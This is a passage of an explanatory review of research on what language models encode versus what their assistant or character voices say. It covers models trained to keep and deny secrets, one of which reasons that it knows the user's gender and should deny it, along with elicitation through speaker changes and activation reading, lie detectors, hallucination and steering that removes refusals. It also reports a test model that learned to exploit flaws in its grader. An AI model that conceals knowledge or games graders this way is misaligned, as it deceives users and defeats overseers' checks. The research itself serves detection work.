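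The researchers also trained models to keep two other kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. To check that it had learned the word, they asked it for a hint about any word, and its hints pointed to the secret one. Another model follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding, but refuses to reveal what the instruction says. For example, if the coded instruction is to write in the style of a telegram, a user who asks when the first smartphones appeared gets the answer in that style. The researchers checked that this model followed coded instructions it had not seen in training.

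### The user's line and the network's activations

Cywiński and colleagues then tested how well a separate small language model could guess each secret from a direct question about it and the test model's reply. In some trials the guessing model also received other evidence, such as a line the test model had written as the user, or a reading of the test model's activations. For the coded instruction, the figures below measure how close in meaning the best of five guesses came to the right answer.

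| Evidence | User's gender | Coded instruction | Secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply alone | 50% | 13% | 1% |
| A line written as the user | 98% | 97% | 7% |
| The best reading of activations | 87% | 52% | 4% |

The assistant's answers about the user's gender were right half the time, no better than guessing, so they were worthless as evidence of what the model knew. When the same model wrote the user's side of the dialogue, the user stated the gender instilled in training. Cywiński and colleagues had expected this because the secrecy training mainly shaped what the assistant says.

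A fixed habit of writing users as women can't explain the 98%, because that figure is an average over the female and male versions. Such a habit would average 50%, just as guesses cancel out in Zhang's twin scenes.

An observer who already knows that a model makes one of the two assumptions can tell from this result which one it makes. But a single line in which the model writes a user stating their gender would not reveal that the model had a secret, because an ordinary model writing such a line also has to name a gender.

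The assistant could sometimes reveal the secret in its own voice too. A method that kept the assistant as the speaker led to 95% correct guesses about gender, but during tuning, ten wordings of this method scored from 45% to 88%. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

Cywiński and colleagues read activations from a middle layer of the network. For gender, they read them at a word like "my" in the user's question. The most successful method used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many components, each with a short description of the text that tends to trigger it. With these descriptions, the guessing model was right 87% of the time. It was right 58 to 66% of the time with other ways of turning the same activations into words, one of which sometimes produced words for both genders.

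Descriptions can mislead a guesser looking for hints of gender, so descriptions taken in the same way from the original Gemma model served as a control. On everyday questions about health and habits, the trained model's descriptions raised correct guesses from 52% to 85%, compared with 50% for the original model's. The signal therefore came from the training, not from stereotypes in the questions.

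The secret word was much harder to find. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which may then leave little trace in the activations. When users asked for hints instead, the model had to use the word, and reading its activations raised the share of correct guesses from 42% to about 85%. So failing to find the secret in the activations during a refusal doesn't show that the weights lack the information.

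Later work on similar models has produced mixed results, and how much a method finds depends heavily on the set-up. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports that an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations, scored 0.79 on average at finding secret words, while a sparse autoencoder scored 0.51. On direct questions about gender, the autoencoder reached 58%, compared with 87% in the original study.

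Changing the speaker didn't help much with the secret word either. Under pressure, the model usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". It was much more likely to give the right word in another language, so the training had apparently suppressed the English word but not the idea. In this case the denial was tied to a word as well as to the assistant, and asking a different character in English would have missed what the model knew.

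### Whether the secret is more than a reflex

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) questions whether such test models hold the beliefs they deny. A model trained to say that it doesn't know the user's gender may have learned the reply as a conditioned reflex. Similarly, a model trained to give hints about "gold" may have learned which hints to give without having anything like knowledge of the word.

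To test this for gender, they used tasks unlike the training examples. One was to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the verb ending differs for a woman and a man. The original female version still assumed a male user 23% of the time. This suggests that its assumption that the user was female was real but less firm than the 400 questions had indicated.

Cooney and colleagues trained new versions that reason in writing before they answer. The version based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on its assumption in 78% of the unfamiliar tasks, and the one based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. Even a perfect version would score below 100%, because some tasks can be answered well without considering gender. When a user asked directly, one of these models wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user it had no information.

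Here the statement and its denial appear in the same response. But the training examples included reasoning of this kind, so the model may have learned to write such reasoning even if the network reaches its answer in another way. The translations are better evidence because the choice of French endings depends on the assumption. Lee and colleagues relied on the same distinction when their simulated survey respondents denied knowing certain products, though the respondents' ratings suggested that the network knew them.

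*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests internal probes on censored answers. A language model labels each answer truthful or deceptive, using only the question and the final answer. These labels can show that an answer is false, but not that the model that gave it encodes the truth.

### When the other speaker makes things up

The two studies used very different models, but in both, the network withheld or denied information as an assistant and supplied it elsewhere. A denial can therefore be specific to one speaker, in which case an observer can learn almost nothing about the weights from it, just as with a denial from a character told to be ignorant.

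*Split Personality Training* (2026) supports this conclusion. The study trained a second, honest persona into a network and tried it on a test model from Anthropic that had learned to exploit invented flaws in the system that graded its answers. The honest persona detected this hidden behaviour with 96% accuracy. It often listed the flaws even in an empty conversation, with no suspicious answer to comment on. The paper notes that some of the accuracy may come from shortcuts learned in training.

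The freer speaker may also add false claims. Casademunt and colleagues print sample answers from Qwen3-32B, produced by various methods, to a question about how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after his Nobel Peace Prize. Seven of the answers no longer repeat the official line, but they give his wife, the poet Liu Xia, seven different wrong names, including Wang Jie, Zhang Lili and Zhu Yu.

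At least five other answers correctly name Liu Xia. If the network had only been inventing names, hers should have come up no more often than Wang Jie, so the repetition is good evidence that the weights encode the correct name. But each detail needs its own check, because one of these answers says that her husband died in 2021, when he died in 2017.

The guessing baseline also differs greatly from one reference fact to another:

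| Reference fact | Could an ignorant speaker guess it? |
|---|---|
| Videos of a 2019 clash in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely | Easily |
| Charter 08, which Liu Xiaobo helped to write, called for democratic freedoms | Fairly easily |
| Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, settled in the United States | Sometimes |
| Li Hongzhi left China in 1996 | Rarely |
| Charter 08 drew on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 | Very rarely |

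A speaker described as unbiased may also guess the direction of the answer. If the official account says that the authorities treated a dissident's family lawfully, an obvious guess is that the authorities harassed and watched the family. That guess would often match a reference fact even if the network had learned nothing about the family.

Pooling several answers makes lucky matches more likely, because a detail counts as a success if one answer mentions it and none contradicts it. If an ignorant speaker mentions a vague detail in 10% of answers and omits it from the rest, the chance that it appears at least once in ten answers is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The figures for single answers are less affected by lucky matches.

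Casademunt and colleagues did not measure how many reference facts a speaker would state by guessing. One could estimate this with questions about made-up dissidents and protests, since anything an unbiased speaker reported about them would be a guess. The rise from 15% to 62% for DeepSeek-R1 is probably too large to come from guessing alone, especially as contradictions fell at the same time. But without a guessing baseline, we can't tell how much of the 62% reflects facts in the weights. The best evidence is a set of specific, independent facts, such as a name, a year and a historical model for a document, that all match an outside source.

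### Trained secrets and natural suppression

Having the model write the user's side of the dialogue almost completely exposed the gender secret, but it slightly lowered the censored models' scores, from 43 to 38 for Qwen3-32B and from 17 to 16 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Tests on the trained secrets alone would have suggested that the scores would rise.

The failure was partly technical. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote very short lines as the user, and Qwen3-32B usually went on to write another assistant reply, which was still censored. The choice of character probably matters too, because users know their own gender and can naturally state it, while a user who asks what happened to Liu Xiaobo's family presumably doesn't know. Changing the speaker is most informative when the new character would plausibly know the answer and have no reason to hide it.

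The secret in the gender models is also smaller. It is one of two possible assumptions, learned in a single short round of training. The censored models distort a large body of information, and their developers have not said exactly how they trained this behavior. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise less artificially may be spread more widely through a network and harder to find.

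Censorship can also affect the probabilities a network assigns to statements. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter model gave true statements a higher probability than false ones on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The model gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the government sent troops against civilian protesters in 1989 than to a false alternative. But it gave a lower probability to the true statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre than to a false alternative. The two statements concern different facts, so the model may have learned one better than the other. Still, a low probability for a true statement does not prove ignorance if training may have lowered it.

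A lie-detection method can work on one kind of falsehood and fail on another. Casademunt and colleagues think detecting lies may be surprisingly easy, because their censored models judged their own false answers so well. Cooney and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion after testing three detectors that used activations or probabilities. The median balanced accuracy was 81 to 85% when a prompt had told the model to lie, but 50 to 65% on models trained to hide something.

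The results are compatible because some of the false statements are about the world and others are about the model's own behaviour. A model can check a claim about Tiananmen Square against other facts in its weights, whoever made the claim. Checking "I have no information about your gender" requires information about how the model treats users, and the weights may shape that behaviour without containing a description of it.

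## Expert characters that invent details

When Qwen3-32B gave Liu Xiaobo's wife seven wrong names, a reader who didn't know her real name could not tell they were wrong. The risk is greater when the character is an expert. People expect exact doses, case names and dates from a doctor, a lawyer or a librarian, and a network writing as one of these experts can supply them whether or not it has a record of them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions a $5,000 fine for lawyers who had believed the invented cases in their legal research were real.

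### A citation taken apart

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles are wrong, and so are the years, since the dissertation dates from 2001.

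The speakers here were ordinary assistants. Suppose the user had told the model it was a university librarian with thirty years' experience, then asked for a full citation. The reply might look like a catalogue entry, but its parts would have different origins.

| Part of the reply | Where it comes from | Could a network without the citation produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of a catalogue entry | The role | Always |
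| Confident tone, no hedging | The role and post-training | Always |
| The field, machine learning | The weights | Only if it knows something about Kalai |
| The year | The weights or a guess | About one time in ten |
| The exact title | The weights | Almost never |

The question gave only Kalai's name, so the field probably came from the models' weights. All three models seem to have known roughly who he is. GPT-4o's year was off by one, but a random guess from a ten-year range would fall within a year of the right answer about 30% of the time.

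When the librarian character gives an exact title, the exactness alone is very weak evidence that the network knows the right title, because a network that didn't know it would give an exact one too.

### Whether expert roles make answers more accurate

An expert role cannot add facts to a model's weights, but it could help the model recall facts already stored there. *Principled Personas* (2025) measures this effect as the model's score with the expert role minus its score with no role, and proposes that this difference should never be negative. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found better reasoning or structure, while others found little or no consistent improvement on factual questions.

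Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that models were less accurate on factual knowledge when given a role. They tested six models with 12 roles, eight of which were experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and the humanities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest role descriptions and 66.3% with the longest.

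On a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of ten, long expert descriptions lowered the scores by 0.65 points for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one case, a small Mistral model had to give the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it began by counting "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" and got the answer wrong.

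Scores rose in five of the eight categories, including science and technology (0.60 points) and extracting information from a text (0.65). Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to the structure of the expert's answers, which was closer to the judging model's expected format, rather than to new facts. The role had improved the presentation, and we can infer less about the weights from presentation than from any other part of an expert's answer.

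The results differed for models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering. Every role improved their reasoning, coding and science scores, and an expert in the right field did little or no better than a random character. The benefit seems to have come from the longer prompt.

Results are more mixed in medicine. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks and lowered it by a similar amount in primary care. Human clinicians who reviewed the models' reasoning reported low confidence in 95.9% of their own judgements, so even real experts may struggle to tell when a simulated expert is reasoning well.

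A factual claim from an expert character therefore deserves about as much trust as the same claim from the plain assistant, and perhaps slightly less on exam-style questions.

### How a familiar name unlocks an answer

Models sometimes decline to answer, and researchers have traced part of the reason in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, and it continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, but a sport is the most likely thing to follow those words. When they asked for his sport in the chat format, the assistant apologised and said it could find no record of him.

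The researchers broke the activations into components, much as the sparse autoencoder did in Cywiński and colleagues' work. The chat format switches on a group of "can't answer" components, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, switches on recognition components, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The network then produces the most likely sport, which for Jordan is basketball. When the researchers switched on the recognition components for Batkin, the assistant named sports seemingly at random, including chess.

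This mechanism responds to the name, so it can fail when the network recognises a person but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the assistant named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by a less well-known researcher. The recognition components were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them eventually made the assistant decline to answer. This account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong to have much effect, and switching on the "unknown name" components was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

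Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar signals in smaller open models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One component was active for "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and "20 Angry Men".

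To test whether these components affect behaviour, they added a multiple of a component's direction d to the activations x:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all questions, and it even declined to answer a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

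Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training had apparently connected an existing recognition signal to the assistant's refusals. The "unknown" direction also made later parts of the network attend less to the name, from which they usually retrieve facts about it. A false signal of unfamiliarity could therefore both trigger a refusal and make the fact harder to retrieve.

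*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Pushing activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals to 100% for well-known names, and pushing towards "familiar" lowered them to 0% for obscure and invented ones. A different direction in later layers could suppress refusals without changing the familiarity signal, so recognising a name and declining to answer are separate steps.

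Some models distinguish famous names from invented ones internally but almost never decline to answer or express doubt. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four models from the Polish Bielik family on famous, obscure and invented names. Before a model wrote anything, a measure of how its activity was spread across its units separated famous names from invented ones in 95 to 100% of pairs. The measure separated famous people from obscure real people about as well, so the odd spelling of invented names can't explain the result. But in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom didn't exist, the models declined twice and hedged once.

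An exact answer from one of these models is therefore almost no evidence that it has a record of the fact. At least 837 of the 840 answers about invented athletes were direct assertions, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If a model answered every question about things it had a record of and only one in five about things it didn't, an answer would have a ratio of 5.

Recognizing a name is also weak evidence that a model can describe the person accurately. The smallest Bielik model separated the names nearly perfectly, but none of the 42 famous athletes was described correctly in all five of its attempts. The largest model did this for 19 athletes, or 33 under a more lenient standard that forgave omissions and cut-off answers. The small models often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

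However, fame alone doesn't explain which wrong answer a model picks. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between scientists. One version of Claude was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% of the time otherwise. The paper attributes the errors to links between a person and a particular award, institution or field. That would fit the Karpathy error, where the model supplied a paper strongly linked to the same field.

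If the chat format triggers the model's habit of declining to answer, a prompt that replaces the assistant with a confident professor could weaken that habit. This is only a conjecture, because neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Brzezinka varied the character.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues explain why a network would produce false details even if its training text contained no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, while someone else's may appear only in an obituary.

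The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how often the network will get a question whose answer was not in that text. The argument holds even if the network retains every fact that appeared once.

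With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the network's probabilities are from actual frequencies. If N is 100 million, s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%.

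The result depends on δ being small. Prediction training lowers δ, because a network whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could predict its training text better by rescaling them. A system that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no such errors, but it would predict text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider these errors unavoidable only for base models that predict well. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gave an earlier version of the argument that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

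### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach the assistant to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined in 2025 gave no credit for it.

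They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, and the disagreement suggests that it was guessing. The real date is in autumn.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

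points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is only 50% sure would expect to lose four points by answering.

This explains why developers might tolerate guessing, but it doesn't show how much of a given model's guessing comes from tests. Developers can also train models not to guess. Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2, and the model declined some questions about unknown names.

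### Characters who are not allowed to be ignorant

An essay on an AI alignment forum describes a similar pressure in terms of characters. A network may be writing a character who would realistically not know the answer to a question, so "I don't know" is the best prediction. If training marks that reply as wrong, the network has to model the character as someone who does know. Over many examples, it may learn that any character has access to whatever answer is available. The essay suggests that if the training dialogues show only assistants who succeed without difficulty, the network may also learn to write as if whatever a task needs, such as a suitable source to cite, exists.

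If so, the same training could encourage both invented citations and leaks like Mira Sen's. The essay concedes that developers now train models to admit ignorance, but calls this a surface patch. Zhang's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument, because GPT-6 Sol and other proprietary models almost never leaked, even though they have presumably had extensive post-training.

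Forum writers also disagree about how to explain characters that confabulate. One asked ChatGPT to review films that don't exist in the voices of characters known for their honesty. The characters reviewed the films, although on a simple reading of the simulator view, an honest character should say they have never heard of them. The writer's explanation was that people who haven't seen a film rarely post about it, so the training text contains many reviews and few admissions of ignorance.

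Another writer replied that the network could be simulating Spock, the truthful officer from *Star Trek*, in a world where the film is real, so that what he says is honest and correct there. A third suggested that ChatGPT simulates a skewed sample of people, those who have an answer.

The reply about Spock's world is weak because it can accommodate any false statement. Its author partly admits this, saying that such reframing is possible in essentially all cases. The reply would gain some content if it led to a prediction, such as that Spock would keep the invented plot consistent for the rest of the conversation. But a text predictor would also tend to continue a story consistently, so that test would not separate the two views.

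This disagreement matters less for inferring what the network encodes, because on either view the review is not evidence that the network has a record of the film. Both views also allow the network to represent the title as unfamiliar while the character discusses the film. Similarly, the Bielik models distinguished invented athletes from famous ones but still described the invented ones.

### Wrong answers when the network has the right one

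An expert character can give a false detail even when the network has the true one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such errors from ignorance in small models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They asked each model general-knowledge questions six times with a neutral prompt. They counted the model as knowing the correct answer if it appeared all six times and as ignorant if it never appeared, and they left out questions with results in between.

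They then put the known questions into other prompts. One simply asked for entirely factual answers, and another presented the request as coming from a person with a distinctive background. A third had the model answer as Bob, a weak student who only needs to pass a test, and a fourth began with three wrong answers to other questions. The table gives the share of known questions the models now got wrong, as a range across all three.

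| Prompt | TriviaQA questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Request from a described person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Answering as Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| After three wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual answers. Playing Bob caused barely more errors than asking for factual answers did, so most of these mistakes seem to come from the changed wording rather than the character. Some may also come from the format, because the neutral prompt contained three sample answers and most of the others contained only one.

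Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only about 1 to 3% of the errors caused by ignorance. Classifiers trained on the models' activations also distinguished the two kinds of error better than chance.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it lacked the answer or knew it and still got it wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looked for cases in which a model knows the answer but gives a wrong one with certainty above a set threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) put the frequency of such confident errors at 9 to 43%. They also tested the distinction between ignorance and error by pushing the models' activations in a direction meant to make answers more accurate, reasoning that this can only bring out facts the weights contain. The push reduced errors on known questions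 by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%. Since errors from ignorance also fell, some answers counted as unknown may have been in the weights, or the push may have produced lucky guesses.

Much larger models seem to get facts wrong more often because they fail to recall them than because they never encoded them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the passage leading up to it, supplied the missing detail in more than half of its gradable answers. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them reversed. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not, in reverse, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

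GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Since at most 5% of the facts were not encoded, at least four-fifths of the failures involved facts the models had encoded. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

The definitions account for part of this gap, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The passages, typically about 100 words long, may also have helped the models guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose details that were hard to guess. These facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. A dissertation title that appears on only one or two web pages is much less likely to be in the weights, so ignorance is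 the better explanation when a librarian character gets it wrong.

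## Models that agree about things that do not exist

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the disagreement suggested that it was guessing. But a librarian character who gives the same dissertation title in ten separate conversations is not necessarily drawing on a record, because language models also agree, with themselves and with each other, about things that somebody has just made up.

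### Ten answers to one question

In repeated sampling, an observer puts the same question to a model several times, each time in a fresh conversation. Comparing the wording of the replies would be misleading, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The semantic entropy is

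H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of an answer from group c. If an observer can't see the network's probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose an observer asks a historian character ten times for the year of an obscure battle. The entropy of the answers, using natural logarithms, is as follows.

| Ten answers | Calculation | H |
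|---|---|---|
| 1412 every time | −(1 × log 1) | 0 |
| 1412 nine times, 1421 once | −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Five different years, twice each | −5 × (0.2 log 0.2) | 1.61 |

The strength of the evidence in the first row depends on how the network would guess if it had no record of the battle. If it would choose evenly among five years, all ten answers would match about once in two million attempts. If it gave one plausible year 95% of the probability, they would match about 60% of the time, so the agreement would be almost worthless as evidence.

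Ten answers will also miss an alternative with a probability of 10% about 35% of the time. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes a correction for unseen answers. Drawing more answers takes more computation, but *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with 41% fewer answers for the same performance.

### How well disagreement predicts mistakes

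Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues reported 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning.

Later results are weaker. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found an average of only 0.61 over 18 combinations of models and question sets. They attribute this to the grouping, because the standard software often treated "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" as different answers. When they trained a small network to compare only the relevant fact, the average rose to 0.73 overall and from 0.58 to 0.84 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Half of their combinations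 involved questions about images, so the comparison with the 2024 results is loose. None of their models had more than about 8 billion parameters.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a network lacks the fact either, as Qwen3-32B's mix of right and wrong names for Liu Xiaobo's wife showed.

### A quiz on imaginary physics

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write hard multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and to mark one of the four choices as correct. In their example, the question is which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", and the marked answer is the neutrino and the neutron. Physics has no Peterson interaction, so the question has no true answer. A second model then answered the questions in a new conversation, with the choices in a different order.

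Some of the questions were direct. For others, the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about its invented concept and then based a question on that paragraph, which the second model never saw.

The 13 models came from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 8,840 questions on 17 subjects, from mathematics to religion. The table shows how often different ways of answering led to the marked choice.

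| Way of choosing | Direct questions | Questions based on a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | 25% | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues' own guesses | 35% | 55% |
| Taking the choice a network finds most predictable as text | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| The 13 models | 54% | 86% |

The models' rates exclude questions they declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus declined most often, answering 44% of the direct questions but 87% of those based on a paragraph. On direct questions, models did best when they or a model in the same family had written the question.

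Clues in the wording explain part of this. In the questions based on a paragraph, the marked choice was usually the longest, and people who had no idea what the concept was could answer 55% correctly. But no simple rule Zhou and colleagues tried came near 86%. Questions also became easier to match as a model wrote more. The fifth question in a series was easier than the first, and long questions were easier than short ones.

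Zhou and colleagues think the models agree mainly because developers train them on largely the same text. The models can't simply be remembering the invented concepts, because web searches for more than 90% of them found nothing relevant. Networks trained on similar text apparently extend it in similar ways. Post-training isn't necessary, since the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the chat versions. GPT-NeoX, an older 20-billion-parameter model trained on far less text, scored close to chance. That fits the shared-text explanation, but older models may also have been worse at multiple-choice questions in general. Some newer models may have trained on each other's output, which would have the same effect as training on the same text. Zhou and colleagues did not test the two possibilities separately.

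When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, many of the models often recognized that the concept was invented. They said so much less often when "the concept does not exist" was offered as a fifth choice. There was a similar gap with Zhang's game characters, where the model could state what a character had not heard but still had the character repeat it.

These rates can serve as a guessing baseline. If models choose the marked answer 86% of the time when there is nothing to know, then a correct answer to a similar question about a real concept favors knowledge over guessing by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.86, or about 1.2. An observer who started at even odds would move to at most 54%. If the observer had assumed a baseline of 25% because there are four choices, they would have moved to as much as 80%. Exam questions written by people may contain fewer clues, so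 their baseline is probably lower than 86%, but it shouldn't be assumed to be 25% without checking.

### Agreement that comes from a role

A character with a settled worldview can be consistent and wrong. If a simulated Aristotle is asked ten times whether the Earth moves and denies it every time, the entropy of those answers is zero, and his answers about falling stones and the fixed stars will probably also fit that view.

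The assistant is a stable character too, and post-training can make its answers more uniform. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models questions about common misconceptions, repeating each question ten times. All ten answers meant the same thing for 28.5% of the questions with the chat version of Qwen3-14B, and for 1.0% with the base version. For another model, the share was 0% before post-training, 1.5% after training on sample replies, and 4.0% after training on people's or models' preferences between replies. The effect varies widely between models, with shares of 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

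In Liu's largest test, all ten answers had the same meaning for 40% of the 790 questions. A different way of grouping the answers put the figure at 79%, so the exact share means little. When all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The answers may agree so often because the chat model nearly always continues a question as the same speaker, whereas a base model can continue it as many different ones. If so, some of the agreement reflects the choice of speaker and adds nothing to the evidence about the weights.

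### Mistakes that come out the same every time

The main objection to consistency checks is that models repeat many of their mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Their definition excludes inventions that the model repeats every time, and their method does not detect them.

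Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. As Qwen and Llama models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether a model repeats its answer therefore misses a larger share of errors in larger models.

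Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are expected, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their consistency. The results for classifiers trained on the models' activations are more informative, because they also did worse on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86 compared with 0.86 to 0.96. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on one set of questions, which gives some idea of how common such errors are.

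Rephrasing the request doesn't always expose these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* took questions that the models could answer correctly and put them in two new settings, one where a child asked for help with a school project and one where the model answered as Bob, the student who only needs to pass. Both settings produced confident mistakes. For Llama on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by semantic entropy, the two sets of confident mistakes overlapped by 17%, compared with 3% for randomly chosen sets of mistakes. So a model can repeat a wrong answer across settings even when it has given the right one elsewhere.

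Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most measures of a model's uncertainty only sort its answers into clusters, without checking the answers against the facts. One objection is that uncertainty is supposed to measure what a model believes, so a model convinced of a falsehood should score as certain. They accept this for research but reject it for safety, where users need to know which answers are wrong.

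The objection is stronger when the question is what a network encodes, because a repeated error may well be stored in the weights. A model that names France as the reigning world champion has stored an outdated fact. But the models had stored nothing about the Peterson interaction and seem to have constructed the same answer on the spot, so even a very stable answer need not have been stored.

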